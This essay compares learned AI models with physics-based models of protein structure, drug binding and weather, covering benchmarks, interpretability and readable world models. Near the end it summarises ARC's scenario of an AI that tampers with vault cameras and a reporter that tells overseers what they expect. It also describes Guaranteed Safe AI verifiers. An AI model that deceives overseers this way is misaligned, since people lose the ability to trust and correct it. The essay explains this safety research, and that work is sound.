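CASP16 included a rough natural experiment on the effect of data. Several targets came from the ROOL family of RNAs, which had no published structure. A standard search found 551 related sequences for one member and 43 for another. The best predictions for both were poor, but the first scored higher, at 0.376 compared with 0.284 for the second. A large alignment also seems to have helped several groups find the right overall fold for OLE, another RNA without a template.

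### Antibodies and drug molecules

Proteins that have interacted for millions of years often show coevolution across the surface where they touch. An antibody and its target don't, because the immune system develops the antibody within weeks of an infection. A network that relies on coevolution therefore lacks its best evidence for how the two bind.

The most successful group on immune complexes at CASP16 began with docking, a traditional method that places two molecules together in many positions and scores each position with an energy formula. The group then used several versions of AlphaFold to generate and refine more candidates. Its results were still poor for three of the eight targets, and Kryshtafovych says it is unclear how much the docking contributed. Mao and Yang report that in 2026 the EnsembleFold system that won on single proteins also ranked first on immune complexes, but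 they again give no scores.

With drug-like ligands, AlphaFold 3 was clearly ahead. In *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) scored predictions from 0 to 1 by how well they reproduced the contacts between ligand and protein. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.80 and the best entrant 0.69, though entrants could not yet use AlphaFold 3 for this task. AlphaFold 3's median error in the ligand's position was just over 1 Å, about the accuracy Kryshtafovych thinks a chemist would need, so roughly half of its predictions met that standard. AutoDock Vina, a widely used docking program, did worse, mainly because it failed on one of the four main sets of targets.

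Nearly all of these proteins were well-known drug targets, and the public archive already held structures of them with other ligands. A new data set from OpenBind, a British open-science project, covers less familiar proteins. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes tests of OpenBind-0, an open network comparable to AlphaFold 3. For an enzyme from the virus EV-A71, at least one of the network's 25 top-ranked predictions was correct for 92 per cent of ligands. For the plant enzyme FatA, the figure was 28 per cent, and the best network reached 39 per cent. For the enzymes that copy the RNA of the dengue and Zika viruses, success rates were below 10 per cent.

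The networks often put the ligand in the wrong pocket of the dengue and Zika enzymes or predicted the wrong shape for the pocket. These enzymes are flexible and unlike most of the training data. Colbert gives no docking results for them, so the low scores are evidence that the networks are weak here, but not that physics-based docking does better. Docking programs also have trouble with pockets that change shape.

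OpenBind's developers added a correction that steers the atoms towards chemically plausible arrangements while the network removes noise from their positions. On a broader set of complexes, the correction raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically possible from 48 to 61 per cent.

### Whether AlphaFold learned an energy function

James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov of Harvard University argued in 2022 that AlphaFold had learned something like the forces between atoms from its training data. They proposed that the alignment gives AlphaFold only a rough starting shape, which the network then improves using a learned energy function. If AlphaFold had learned these forces, it should also do well on molecules unlike any it has seen.

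Researchers tested the idea by running AlphaFold without the alignment. They gave it a protein's sequence and a candidate structure predicted by another program, then used its output to judge how good the candidate was. They repeated this for many candidates, some close to the true structure and some far from it. Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani report in *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics* that AlphaFold ranked the candidates accurately without any evolutionary information, and in a way consistent with physical models of folding. In the terms used earlier for folding simulations, the alignment would solve the search problem and the learned function would supply the energies.

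The experiment is good evidence that AlphaFold can recognise a well-folded protein, but doing so may not require physics, since Rosetta's statistical terms can help with the same task. A better test is to change the molecule in a way that should change the answer.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four networks: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues in the binding site hold it in place. They replaced, in three different ways, all 11 residues whose side chains touch the ATP, and used the networks to predict the complex again. They also ran molecular dynamics simulations to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay bound.

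| Change to the binding site | Probability of binding in the simulation | What the networks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four placed the ATP correctly or nearly so |
| All 11 residues become glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four kept the ATP in much the same position |
| All 11 become phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0% | Two kept the ATP fully in the site; the others moved it only partly |
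| Each becomes a residue of very different size and polarity | 0% | The ATP stayed in the site, in several cases overlapping the protein's atoms |

The glycine test is weaker than it looks, because the ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and often stayed in place in the simulation. The other two tests are harder to dismiss, because the networks still placed the ATP in the space it had occupied even though bulky side chains now filled it.

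The networks might have memorized CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data. But three of the four behaved the same way with MEK1, which none of them had trained on. The team then made the same three changes to 285 other complexes and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. In more than half of the complexes it had predicted correctly before the changes, AlphaFold 3 still placed the ligand in the same position afterwards.

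Changing the ligand instead of the protein gave more varied results. The team added methyl groups to glucose one by one, which makes it bulkier and removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it. In simulations, the probability of binding fell from 91 per cent to 6 per cent after two additions. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket after the first addition, AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 hardly moved it. When the team gave ATP a positive charge instead of a negative one, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of it away from the positively charged pocket. The networks therefore respond to some physical changes, but too weakly and not reliably.

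Masters and colleagues suspect that the alignment is the cause. Changing 11 residues in a protein of about 300 barely affects which relatives a database search finds, so the network receives almost the same input as before. The training data may also contribute, because they consist of complexes that did form and include no examples of a ligand that fails to bind. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the simulations and basic chemistry are the only checks on the predictions.

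The same insensitivity appears in whole proteins. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, altered 200 proteins with the changes that should do the most damage, such as replacing small oily residues with large polar ones. AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold for the average single-chain protein when 40 per cent of the residues were changed. Its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction at 20 per cent.

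Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold relies heavily on memorised templates. Their results only partly fit that explanation, because AlphaFold's predicted folds were just as resistant to change for proteins with no close relative in the training data. ESMFold, which uses no alignment, changed its predictions much more when 20 to 40 per cent of the residues were different. This is consistent with the alignment playing a large part in AlphaFold's resistance, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

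These results are consistent with Roney and Ovchinnikov's. AlphaFold can be good at picking the right shape for a real protein from several candidates but bad at predicting when a protein will not fold or a ligand will not bind. A force field handles both tasks with one formula, if the simulation runs long enough.

### How strongly a drug binds

A chemist with a promising drug molecule often wants to know whether a small change, such as replacing a hydrogen atom with chlorine, would make it bind more tightly. Free-energy perturbation (FEP) answers this with molecular dynamics. The program simulates the original molecule A, and for each snapshot calculates what the energy would be if A were the altered molecule B:

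$$\Delta G_{A\to B} = -RT\,\ln\left\langle e^{-(E_B-E_A)/RT}\right\rangle_A$$

The angle brackets mean an average over the snapshots. Suppose the swap adds no energy in half of them and 2 kcal/mol in the other half. The formula gives 0.39 kcal/mol, well below the plain average of 1, because molecule B would spend most of its time in the arrangements where the swap adds no energy. If the simulation of A rarely reaches those arrangements, the answer will be wrong, so programs turn A into B through a series of small steps.

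The program does the calculation once in the protein and once in water, then subtracts:

$$\Delta\Delta G = \Delta G_{\text{protein}} - \Delta G_{\text{water}}$$

At room temperature, a result of −1.4 kcal/mol means that B binds about ten times more tightly than A. A chemist can inspect the snapshots to see which contacts changed. But FEP needs a lot of computing and usually an experimental structure to start from.

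Boltz-2, a network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicts binding strength directly. According to PREreview, its developers added a module to a structure-predicting network and trained it on published measurements of binding. *Boltz-2*, the paper that introduced the network, reports that it approaches FEP's accuracy with at least 1,000 times less computation. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, which is more accurate than FEP on public benchmarks and needs no experimental structure.

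The table gives correlations between predicted and measured binding strength, where 1 is perfect. The figures for Boltz-2 and OpenFE, an open-source FEP program, come from *Deep Learning for Protein-Ligand Binding*, and those for IsoDDE from *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. FEP+ is a leading commercial program.

| Benchmark | FEP+ | OpenFE | Boltz-2 | IsoDDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
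| OpenFE set | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| FEP+ set (four proteins) | 0.78 | – | – | 0.85 |

Boltz-2 therefore matched the open-source physics program but did worse than the commercial one. The computational chemist David Pearlman points out that the gap is larger than it seems. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation each method explains, 52 per cent for FEP+ and 38 per cent for Boltz-2. He thinks that difference could decide whether a chemist finds the predictions useful.

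CASP16 provides a blind test of binding strength predictions, with 140 measurements on two proteins. Gilson and colleagues scored the predictions with Kendall's τ, the share of ligand pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The best entrant scored 0.42, ordering about 71 per cent of pairs correctly. Errors in the measurements would limit even a perfect method to about 0.73, or 87 per cent of pairs. Predictions did not improve in a second stage, when the organisers gave entrants the experimental structures, so the weak point was scoring the complexes rather than predicting their shapes. Boltz-2, tested on the same data afterwards, had a correlation of 0.65 with the measurements, compared with 0.54 for the best entrant.

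FEP should have its greatest advantage on proteins with no binding measurements, because its force field does not depend on such measurements. These benchmarks test this poorly, since they mostly contain well-studied drug targets. Researchers also use physics to check the networks' predictions. When they used Boltz-2 to search for molecules that bind the protein TYK2, binding simulations supported eight of its top ten candidates.

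### Proteins that change shape

Many proteins work by switching between shapes, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. CASP16 had ten targets with more than one distinct shape. The assessors counted five partial successes, and a group accurately predicted a previously unknown shape in only one of them. Another target was a flexible link of six residues between two parts of a protein. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes and how common each was. Some used AlphaFold 3 and others approximate molecular dynamics, but none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

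Feldman and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 3 on 15 proteins that switch folds when certain residues change. When they altered those residues, the predicted structures mostly stayed the same.

Molecular dynamics is in principle the natural method for this problem because it follows the motion itself, but simulating a single switch can take far too many steps. BioEmu, a network from Microsoft, generates a large set of plausible shapes without simulating the steps between them, so it doesn't need a new simulation for each protein. Its developers trained it on molecular dynamics simulations, known structures and measurements of protein stability.

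BioEmu is therefore partly a learned emulator, like most of the weather models. If the force field makes a loose shape too stable, a network trained on the simulations will tend to generate that shape too often, unless the experimental data correct the error. Experiments rarely record how much time a protein spends in each shape, so simulation can supply data that are otherwise very hard to get. Kryshtafovych mentions a similar proposal to use molecular dynamics to produce extra training examples for binding strength.

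### Two cases that do not fit the pattern

Across these problems, the networks' advantage generally grows with the amount of related data. They are far ahead on single proteins and ahead on ligands for familiar drug targets, but they struggle with RNAs that have no template and with unfamiliar binding sites. Physics-based methods are seldom accurate on RNA or changing shapes either, and they compete there largely because the networks do badly. FEP is an exception because it gave useful answers before any network could match it.

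One RNA in the Kaggle contest goes against the pattern. On f67, a synthetic molecule with no known relatives and no template, Vfold's experts scored 0.495, while a network entered by the Toyama CE team scored 0.712. The network's prediction is about as close as the experiment could resolve, since the alternative structures that fit the laboratory data agree with one another at only 0.656. But f67 was among the targets used for the public leaderboard, so teams could see whether a change to their program raised the average score. This is also only one molecule, and designed RNAs may be more regular than natural ones.

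IsoDDE is a stronger counterexample. It was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the complexes least similar to its training data, and it produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions on 334 new antibody complexes. From the sequence alone, it also found a hidden binding site on cereblon, a protein that drug researchers had targeted through a different site for 15 years. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi says the results on unfamiliar molecules suggest that IsoDDE's developer "must've done something pretty novel".

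Isomorphic Labs has not published the method, and part of the gain may come from its data. The company uses public and synthetic data and seeks licences for more. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is still finding improvements with public data. If he is right, better methods can partly make up for missing data, and FEP's remaining advantage on unfamiliar targets may not last. OpenBind aims to determine 500,000 protein–ligand structures within five years. Researchers could then measure how much the extra data improves an open network.

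## What can be learned by inspecting each kind of model

The main reason to accept a less accurate model is that people can inspect it when a prediction is wrong. An investigation at ECMWF illustrates this for physics code.

### The missing water in polar clouds

For years the IFS let too much sunlight reach the ocean at around 60 degrees north and south. The error appeared in both next-day and seasonal forecasts, and many other weather and climate models had it too. Forbes, Geer and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing systematic errors in cold-air outbreaks*, traced it to one rule in the convection scheme.

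The first clue came from data assimilation, which compares every short forecast with new observations. Satellite microwave readings differed from the model's values by 5 to 10 K wherever cold polar air was flowing over warmer sea behind a cold front. Those frequencies respond to liquid water but barely to ice, and such cold air holds little vapour, so the model's clouds probably contained too little liquid. Liquid droplets at the top of a cloud also reflect a lot of sunlight, so this shortage could explain both errors.

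The team examined clouds west of South America on 24 August 2013. The 12-hour forecast had put the clouds in the right places, but those in the cold air were almost entirely ice. Radar and lidar satellites that passed over later that day detected supercooled water (liquid below 0 °C) at cloud tops colder than −20 °C. The convection scheme could not produce much supercooled water because it divided cloud into water and ice by temperature alone, with all liquid at 0 °C and all ice at −23 °C. ECMWF had dropped the same rule from its main cloud scheme in 2010 but kept it for convection.

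The team tested a version of the rule in which convective clouds with tops below the 600 hPa level, roughly 4 km up, produce only liquid. They limited the change to these shallower clouds because lowering the temperatures in the rule would have left too much liquid in tall tropical clouds, where falling snow and ice remove the droplets. The new version removed almost all of the sunlight error in the cold air on the test day and reduced the error markedly in a one-year simulation.

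Satellite observations revealed the error, not a reading of the code, and they can also reveal errors in a neural network's forecasts. Readable code helped researchers trace the error to its cause, because the model tracks cloud water and cloud ice as separate quantities and the faulty rule was in one known place. Even so, the work was slow: ECMWF researchers had linked the microwave errors to cold air by 2010, but six years later the fix still needed a more physical version before it could go into daily use. Supercooled clouds also remain a problem elsewhere. Ricaud (2025), in *ERA5 deficit in supercooled liquid water cloud radiative forcing at Dome C*, found that ERA5 underestimates their effect on radiation at a station high on the Antarctic ice sheet.

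### Tuned constants and errors that cancel

Tuning often makes a fault in one part of the IFS code hide a fault in another, and the length of the code matters most in these cases.

Tuning means choosing uncertain constants so that the model's output matches selected observations. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2016), in *The art and science of climate model tuning*, call it a fundamental part of climate modelling that researchers should document more systematically. Climate modellers commonly adjust the constants for clouds, which are the most uncertain, to match the observed balance of radiation at the top of the atmosphere.

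Suppose clouds cover 50 per cent of a region and reflect 40 per cent of the sunlight that hits them, and so reflect 20 per cent of all the sunlight. A model with 40 per cent cover and 50 per cent reflection also gets 20 per cent. If a developer corrects only the cloud cover, the model reflects 25 per cent and its score gets worse. If a warmer climate instead lowers the cover by ten percentage points, true reflection falls to 16 per cent but the original model's reflection falls to 15 per cent, because the two errors no longer cancel.

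Coulon–Decorzens investigated a suspected case of this kind, in which wrong cloud properties offset errors in a climate model's radiation calculations. Saravanan (2021) compares the problem to the Leaning Tower of Pisa, where builders' corrections often had side effects that needed further corrections. In tests of IFS Cycle 50r1, some scores got worse as the code improved, which suggests that weather models have the same problem.

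A reader can therefore understand what a constant does in its formula without knowing why it has its value. Developers may have tuned it to offset an error elsewhere in the code, and only a record of the tuning would show this.

### What a force field explains

A force field is much shorter than a weather code. One person can learn all of its terms in an afternoon, and at any moment in a simulation the program can print the force on an atom and how much of it comes from stretched bonds, electric charge and so on.

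Researchers can inspect every step of a protein-folding simulation, but the steps do not explain why the chain ends up in one particular fold. There are billions of them, and no single step decides the outcome. If the atoms start with slightly different speeds, the chain takes a different path but may still reach the same structure.

The stability of the fold is also a small difference between two large quantities:

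$$\Delta G = \Delta E - T\,\Delta S$$

E is the average energy, calculated from the force field. S is the entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are available to the chain and the water around it. Entropy isn't a term in the force field and can't be determined from a single snapshot. Folding might lower the energy by 60 kcal/mol while the loss of entropy offsets 52 of that, leaving the folded state more stable by 8 kcal/mol. An error of a sixth in either the 60 or the 52 could reverse the result.

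Researchers study a folding simulation much as they would study a laboratory experiment. Lindorff-Larsen's team, for example, had to compare hundreds of folding and unfolding events to find the contacts that matter most for folding. Unlike a laboratory experiment, the simulation records the position of every atom.

### Experiments on Pangu-Weather

The same approach works for a neural network. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) treated Pangu-Weather as if it were an atmosphere and introduced disturbances whose effects are known from theory and earlier studies.

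They first needed a background in which nothing happens. They took the average weather of a season, x̄, and at each step subtracted the change that the network would make to it:

$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - \left[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\right] + f$$

N is one step of Pangu-Weather, and f is any heating the experimenters add. If x equals x̄ and f is zero, the next state is also x̄, so any change must come from the disturbance.

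| Disturbance | Response of Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 °C a day in the tropics, centred on 120°E | The wind pattern that theory predicts near the heating, and waves that spread into both hemispheres, larger in the winter one |
| A dip in the 500 hPa surface over the North Pacific in winter | Storms with fronts, and small storms called polar lows; in summer, much weaker storms and no polar lows |
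| The same dip, 100 m deep, with no wind to match | Wind blew towards the low, then turned until it ran nearly parallel to the height contours after six hours |
| A weak low in the tropical Atlantic in summer | A hurricane, if the low was deeper than about 5 hPa; with all moisture removed, the low died out |

The effects of each local disturbance spread outwards in a physically reasonable way. Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training forbids it. The test without wind is especially informative because ERA5 contains no such state, so the network could not have copied the answer. The wind also turned more slowly when they repeated the test at the equator, where the Earth's rotation affects it least.

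The comparison was mostly qualitative, and the study did not run a physics model on the same four tests. The study also found a flaw in Pangu-Weather, which consists of separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The rate of change jumps when the program switches between them.

A network can do well in some tests without having learned a general law. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the team fine-tuned it to output the force of gravity, the results were nonsense, and the implied law changed with the subset of data. Pangu-Weather passed four tests that are harder than simple prediction, but it could still fail in the way the learned climate models did over a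 warmer ocean.

### Features inside GraphCast

Other researchers examine the list of 512 numbers that GraphCast keeps at each mesh node. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list v as a sum of a few standard patterns:

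$$v \approx b + \sum_{k=1}^{4096} \alpha_k\, d_k, \qquad \text{with at most 32 of the } \alpha_k \text{ different from zero}$$

Each pattern d_k is a "feature", and α_k measures how active it is at that node. Training on 40 years of GraphCast's internal states finds the patterns that reproduce the lists most closely. The features are unlabeled, so people have to map where each one is active and work out what it might represent.

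MacMillan and Ouellette found features in GraphCast that were active in tropical cyclones, over hot deserts, in rainforests during the day and in the tropical rain belt. Two features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although the model receives no data on sea ice. This is only a correlation, and the researchers say that showing cause would take further work.

In one of two checks, they used the cyclone feature as a detector and compared its output with maps of real cyclones. They scored the match by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector finds most of the cyclone area and raises few false alarms. The feature scored 0.48, while the best of the 512 original numbers scored 0.01.

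As a second check, MacMillan and Ouellette forecast Hurricane Ida of 2021 several times, multiplying the feature's activity by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step. Higher activity produced a stronger storm and lower activity a weaker one, while the path stayed roughly the same. For moderate changes, the wind around the eye still matched the pressure gradient, as physics requires. The largest increase produced an impossible runaway storm. This is the best evidence so far that GraphCast uses an internal quantity with a recognisable meaning, though they note that later layers may have corrected some of the errors introduced by the change.

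They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random, untrained parameters. Its features had daily and yearly rhythms too, so these rhythms alone are not evidence that the network learned anything. Some features of the trained network followed the shape of its mesh instead of the weather. No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled weather pattern diverts the usual flow (the best score was 0.1).

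The features also depend on the autoencoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five for the same layer, with different random starting values, and tested them on 205 cyclones. The best cyclone feature was a different one each time, and its F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. To measure how widely information about a cyclone is spread, they gave each feature a share p of the total match and calculated:

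$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Two features with equal shares count as 2, and two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 count as 1.2. In the main autoencoder, a cyclone's position was spread over 18.5 features by this measure and its intensity over about 700. A label such as "the cyclone feature" therefore simplifies a good deal. In all five fits, from the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers onwards, the best feature matches the cyclone's position six hours ahead better than its present position, so the forecast seems to form partway through the network.

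### Forecasts from unfinished layers

In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) tracked how a forecast develops across a network's layers, without looking for features. They adjusted the internal state after each layer with a simple learned formula, called a translator, and passed it to the network's own decoder. This produced an ordinary weather map showing the forecast at that layer.

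In GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the coarser-grid ArchesWeather, nearly every layer made the forecast more accurate. Early layers changed broad patterns and later ones added detail. Large-scale wind and pressure were in balance from the start, and smaller scales came into balance later.

A surprising amount of the forecast is formed before the first of these layers. When all 16 layers of GraphCast were skipped, the predicted change in the 500 hPa pattern still had a correlation of 0.82 with the change in the full forecast, even though the mesh nodes had exchanged no information. Some of this agreement may come from the translator, since it was trained to match the final state.

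### How much of the networks researchers understand

This work covers a small part of GraphCast. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) counts almost 84 million internal numbers in a single six-hour step of the small version, for the mesh nodes alone. The studies of features left out the numbers carried by the links between nodes. MacMillan and Ouellette describe a few dozen of their 4,096 features. Nobody has yet followed a forecast from the input through a chain of features to the output, as a person could in principle do with the IFS.

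Work on Aurora, which has 1.3 billion parameters, is at an earlier stage. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained simple classifiers to detect physical properties from the model's internal numbers. The classifiers could identify the boundary between land and sea, extreme temperatures and unstable air, but did less well on the rarest events. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) found the seasons among the strongest patterns inside a small version of the model, but not storms.

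In 2025, three groups applied sparse autoencoders to protein language models, the kind of network ESMFold2 builds on. MacMillan and Ouellette cite this work as evidence that such networks learn and use biologically relevant concepts. As of 2023, Nielsen knew of only casual attempts to look inside AlphaFold. Most of the evidence about what AlphaFold learned comes from changing its inputs.

Nielsen also describes what a complete explanation of a network looks like. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers x and y and give the remainder after division by 113. After weeks of work they found that it turns each number into a wave and multiplies the waves:

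$$e^{2\pi i k x/113}\times e^{2\pi i k y/113} = e^{2\pi i k (x+y)/113}$$

The network then finds the answer that best cancels the combined wave. This account fully explains a method neither researcher had expected, but the network was tiny and did one exact task.

### Whether names make a model readable

The comparison so far assumes that code with named variables is easier to understand than a network without them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to read. Replacing them with random strings would leave the mathematics unchanged, but nobody could then tell what the diagram was about.

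Wentworth argues that interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and that naming a part does not do this. A variable called "tree" might not reliably track trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking a neuron. He adds that with networks our ignorance is at least obvious, whereas names can give people false confidence.

If someone renamed temperature "x17" throughout the IFS, the forecast would stay the same, as Wentworth says. But meteorologists could soon recover the variable's meaning, because data assimilation keeps comparing it with measurements from thermometers, balloons and satellites. If the name were wrong, the mismatch would show up within a day. Measurement gives the variable its meaning and makes that meaning far easier to check than a neuron's.

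GraphCast's inputs and outputs, like those of the IFS, are measurable quantities. After each of its short time steps, the state of the IFS still consists of temperatures, winds and other quantities that people can compare with observations. GraphCast advances the forecast six hours at a time, and the 16 layers it uses to compute each step produce intermediate numbers with no assigned physical meaning.

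Wentworth's warning applies better to tuned constants. A constant may be named for the rate at which a cloud mixes with the surrounding air, but if modellers chose its value to get the radiation right, it may partly compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. The charges in a force field have a similar weakness. Chemists choose them so that simulated molecules attract and repel each other correctly, and no instrument can measure the charge of one atom inside a molecule.

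One of several replies to Wentworth's post objected that size affects how easy a model is to understand. A model with five unnamed parameters is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000, though models with a trillion and a quadrillion parameters are both unreadable. Size does little to show whether the IFS, with its millions of lines of code, is easier to understand than GraphCast, with its 36.7 million parameters.

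Another reply is that learning, rather than the use of neural networks, makes a model hard to understand. People can understand a system, even a small neural network, if they decided beforehand what each part should mean. The polar clouds fit this explanation, because someone had written the rule about water and ice for a stated purpose and others could see why it failed. A related reply is that a program that limits what each part can do leaves fewer places to search for a fault. In the IFS, only the convection scheme could have made those clouds out of ice.

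One commenter listed large programs that are both useful and readable, including a game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software and an epidemic simulator. The IFS is another example. Wentworth's supporters answered that a model of the whole world would need millions or billions of parts, too many for people to write and name, so a computer would have to learn them from data. The IFS does not settle that dispute, because people wrote it instead of having a computer learn it from data.

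## Whether AI systems could be held to readable world models

Even if people could build a readable model of the whole world, AI developers might not use it. In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that knowledge in a form people understand may require far more computation than the same knowledge inside a neural network. Developers who insisted on the readable form would then fall behind those who did not.

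### ARC's argument

The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A search program runs many sequences through the network, and the AI carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The network must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly, but people see only the video.

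ARC wants to train an extra part of the network, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter might learn to translate the network's internal representation into answers, or it might learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would give. The two methods give the same answers in every training case that people can judge correctly.

One possible remedy is to raise people's understanding to the network's level. AI assistants would speed up science, and people would learn enough to recognise every trick. ARC's objection is headed "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent is the standard procedure for training neural networks. The objection has four premises:

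1. Gradient descent finds whatever improves the predictions. Science, which here includes all ordinary learning, proceeds by changes that people understand.
2. There is no general reason why both should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For some knowledge, gradient descent may be much cheaper.
3. A safe method may use only a little more computation than training the unsafe system. Otherwise someone will have a strong incentive to build the unsafe one.
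4. A method has to work in every plausible case, so a single plausible failure is enough to reject it.

If all four hold, people may lack the resources to extract some of the network's knowledge, and they will miss any tampering that relies on it. By the same reasoning, a network that developers restrict to human concepts from the start could predict less well than an unrestricted network trained with the same amount of computation.

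The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which ARC does not prove. Christiano and colleagues call it "plausible", and concede in a footnote that someone might still show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can. Their example is that training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold could take far fewer resources than training a model that explains why a particular protein folds as it does.

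They would, however, expect science to do unusually well compared with gradient descent if an AI's concepts differed from ours at the level of fundamental physics, for example atoms instead of solid objects. People can also study the finished network, so they don't have to discover everything for themselves. The report compares this to aliens giving us the code that runs our universe. Working out the rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but with the code it might take only a few. So far, though, researchers understand only a small part of GraphCast.

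### How well weather and proteins fit the argument

Protein folding fits the second premise well. At CASP14, UNRES scored about a third as high as AlphaFold 2, and no developer who needed protein structures would accept that loss to get a readable model.

The gap is much smaller in weather forecasting, and for temperature a simple statistical correction closed more than half of the gap with Google's best ensemble. Some users might well accept the remaining gap in return for a model they can inspect.

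The difference in computing requirements is harder to accept, especially for an AI that plans. Suppose it compares 1,000 possible plans, and each needs its own ten-day forecast. At 30 minutes per forecast, the IFS would occupy its 50 supercomputer nodes for 500 hours, or about three weeks. GraphCast would need less than 17 hours on one chip. A forecaster who runs the model a few times a day hardly notices this difference, but it could make the readable model impractical for planning.

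Neither field is a direct test of the second premise, though. ARC compares gradient descent with science automated by AI assistants, given the same computing budget, whereas people developed the IFS and the force fields at human speed. The learned weather models were also trained on ERA5, which itself depends on the results of science, so AlphaFold is the clearer comparison.

GraphCast and AlphaFold also learned shortcuts to the result rather than fundamental laws. People had found the equations of motion and the main forces between atoms long before, from far less data, but the transformer trained on simulated orbits never found the law of gravity. This agrees with ARC's guess about fundamental physics. Gradient descent did better at predicting the behaviour of systems whose laws are known but which have too many parts to compute exactly.

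### Guaranteed Safe AI

A rival programme lets the AI stay unreadable and puts the readable world model in a separate checking system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier allows a proposed action only if it can prove from both that the action is safe, or that the probability of harm is below a set limit.

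This design partly answers ARC, because the AI can plan with the most accurate predictor available and the readable model only has to cover what the specification mentions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They add that only experience can show whether a readable world model is the easier thing to build in a given field.

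They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. They do not grade weather or protein models, so the examples in the last column are this report's application of their definitions.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | – |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | GraphCast, AlphaFold |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it takes models made by people seriously enough | – |
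| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The IFS comes closest |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | – |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | – |

The IFS is too long for any one expert to audit fully, and its tuned constants keep it well short of Level 4.

The paper acknowledges that making a model readable can make it less accurate. It says it is unlikely that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and that there may be a "fundamental trade-off" in such cases. It suggests that the model should list everything a person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier would then have to show that the plan is safe whatever the person does.

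They also give a simple rule for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A ten-day IFS forecast has 1,600 steps. Over that many steps, with ε at one in a thousand, the rule guarantees only a 20 per cent probability of safety. Raising that to 99 per cent would require an ε of about six in a million.

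### Dickson's objections and Ammann's reply

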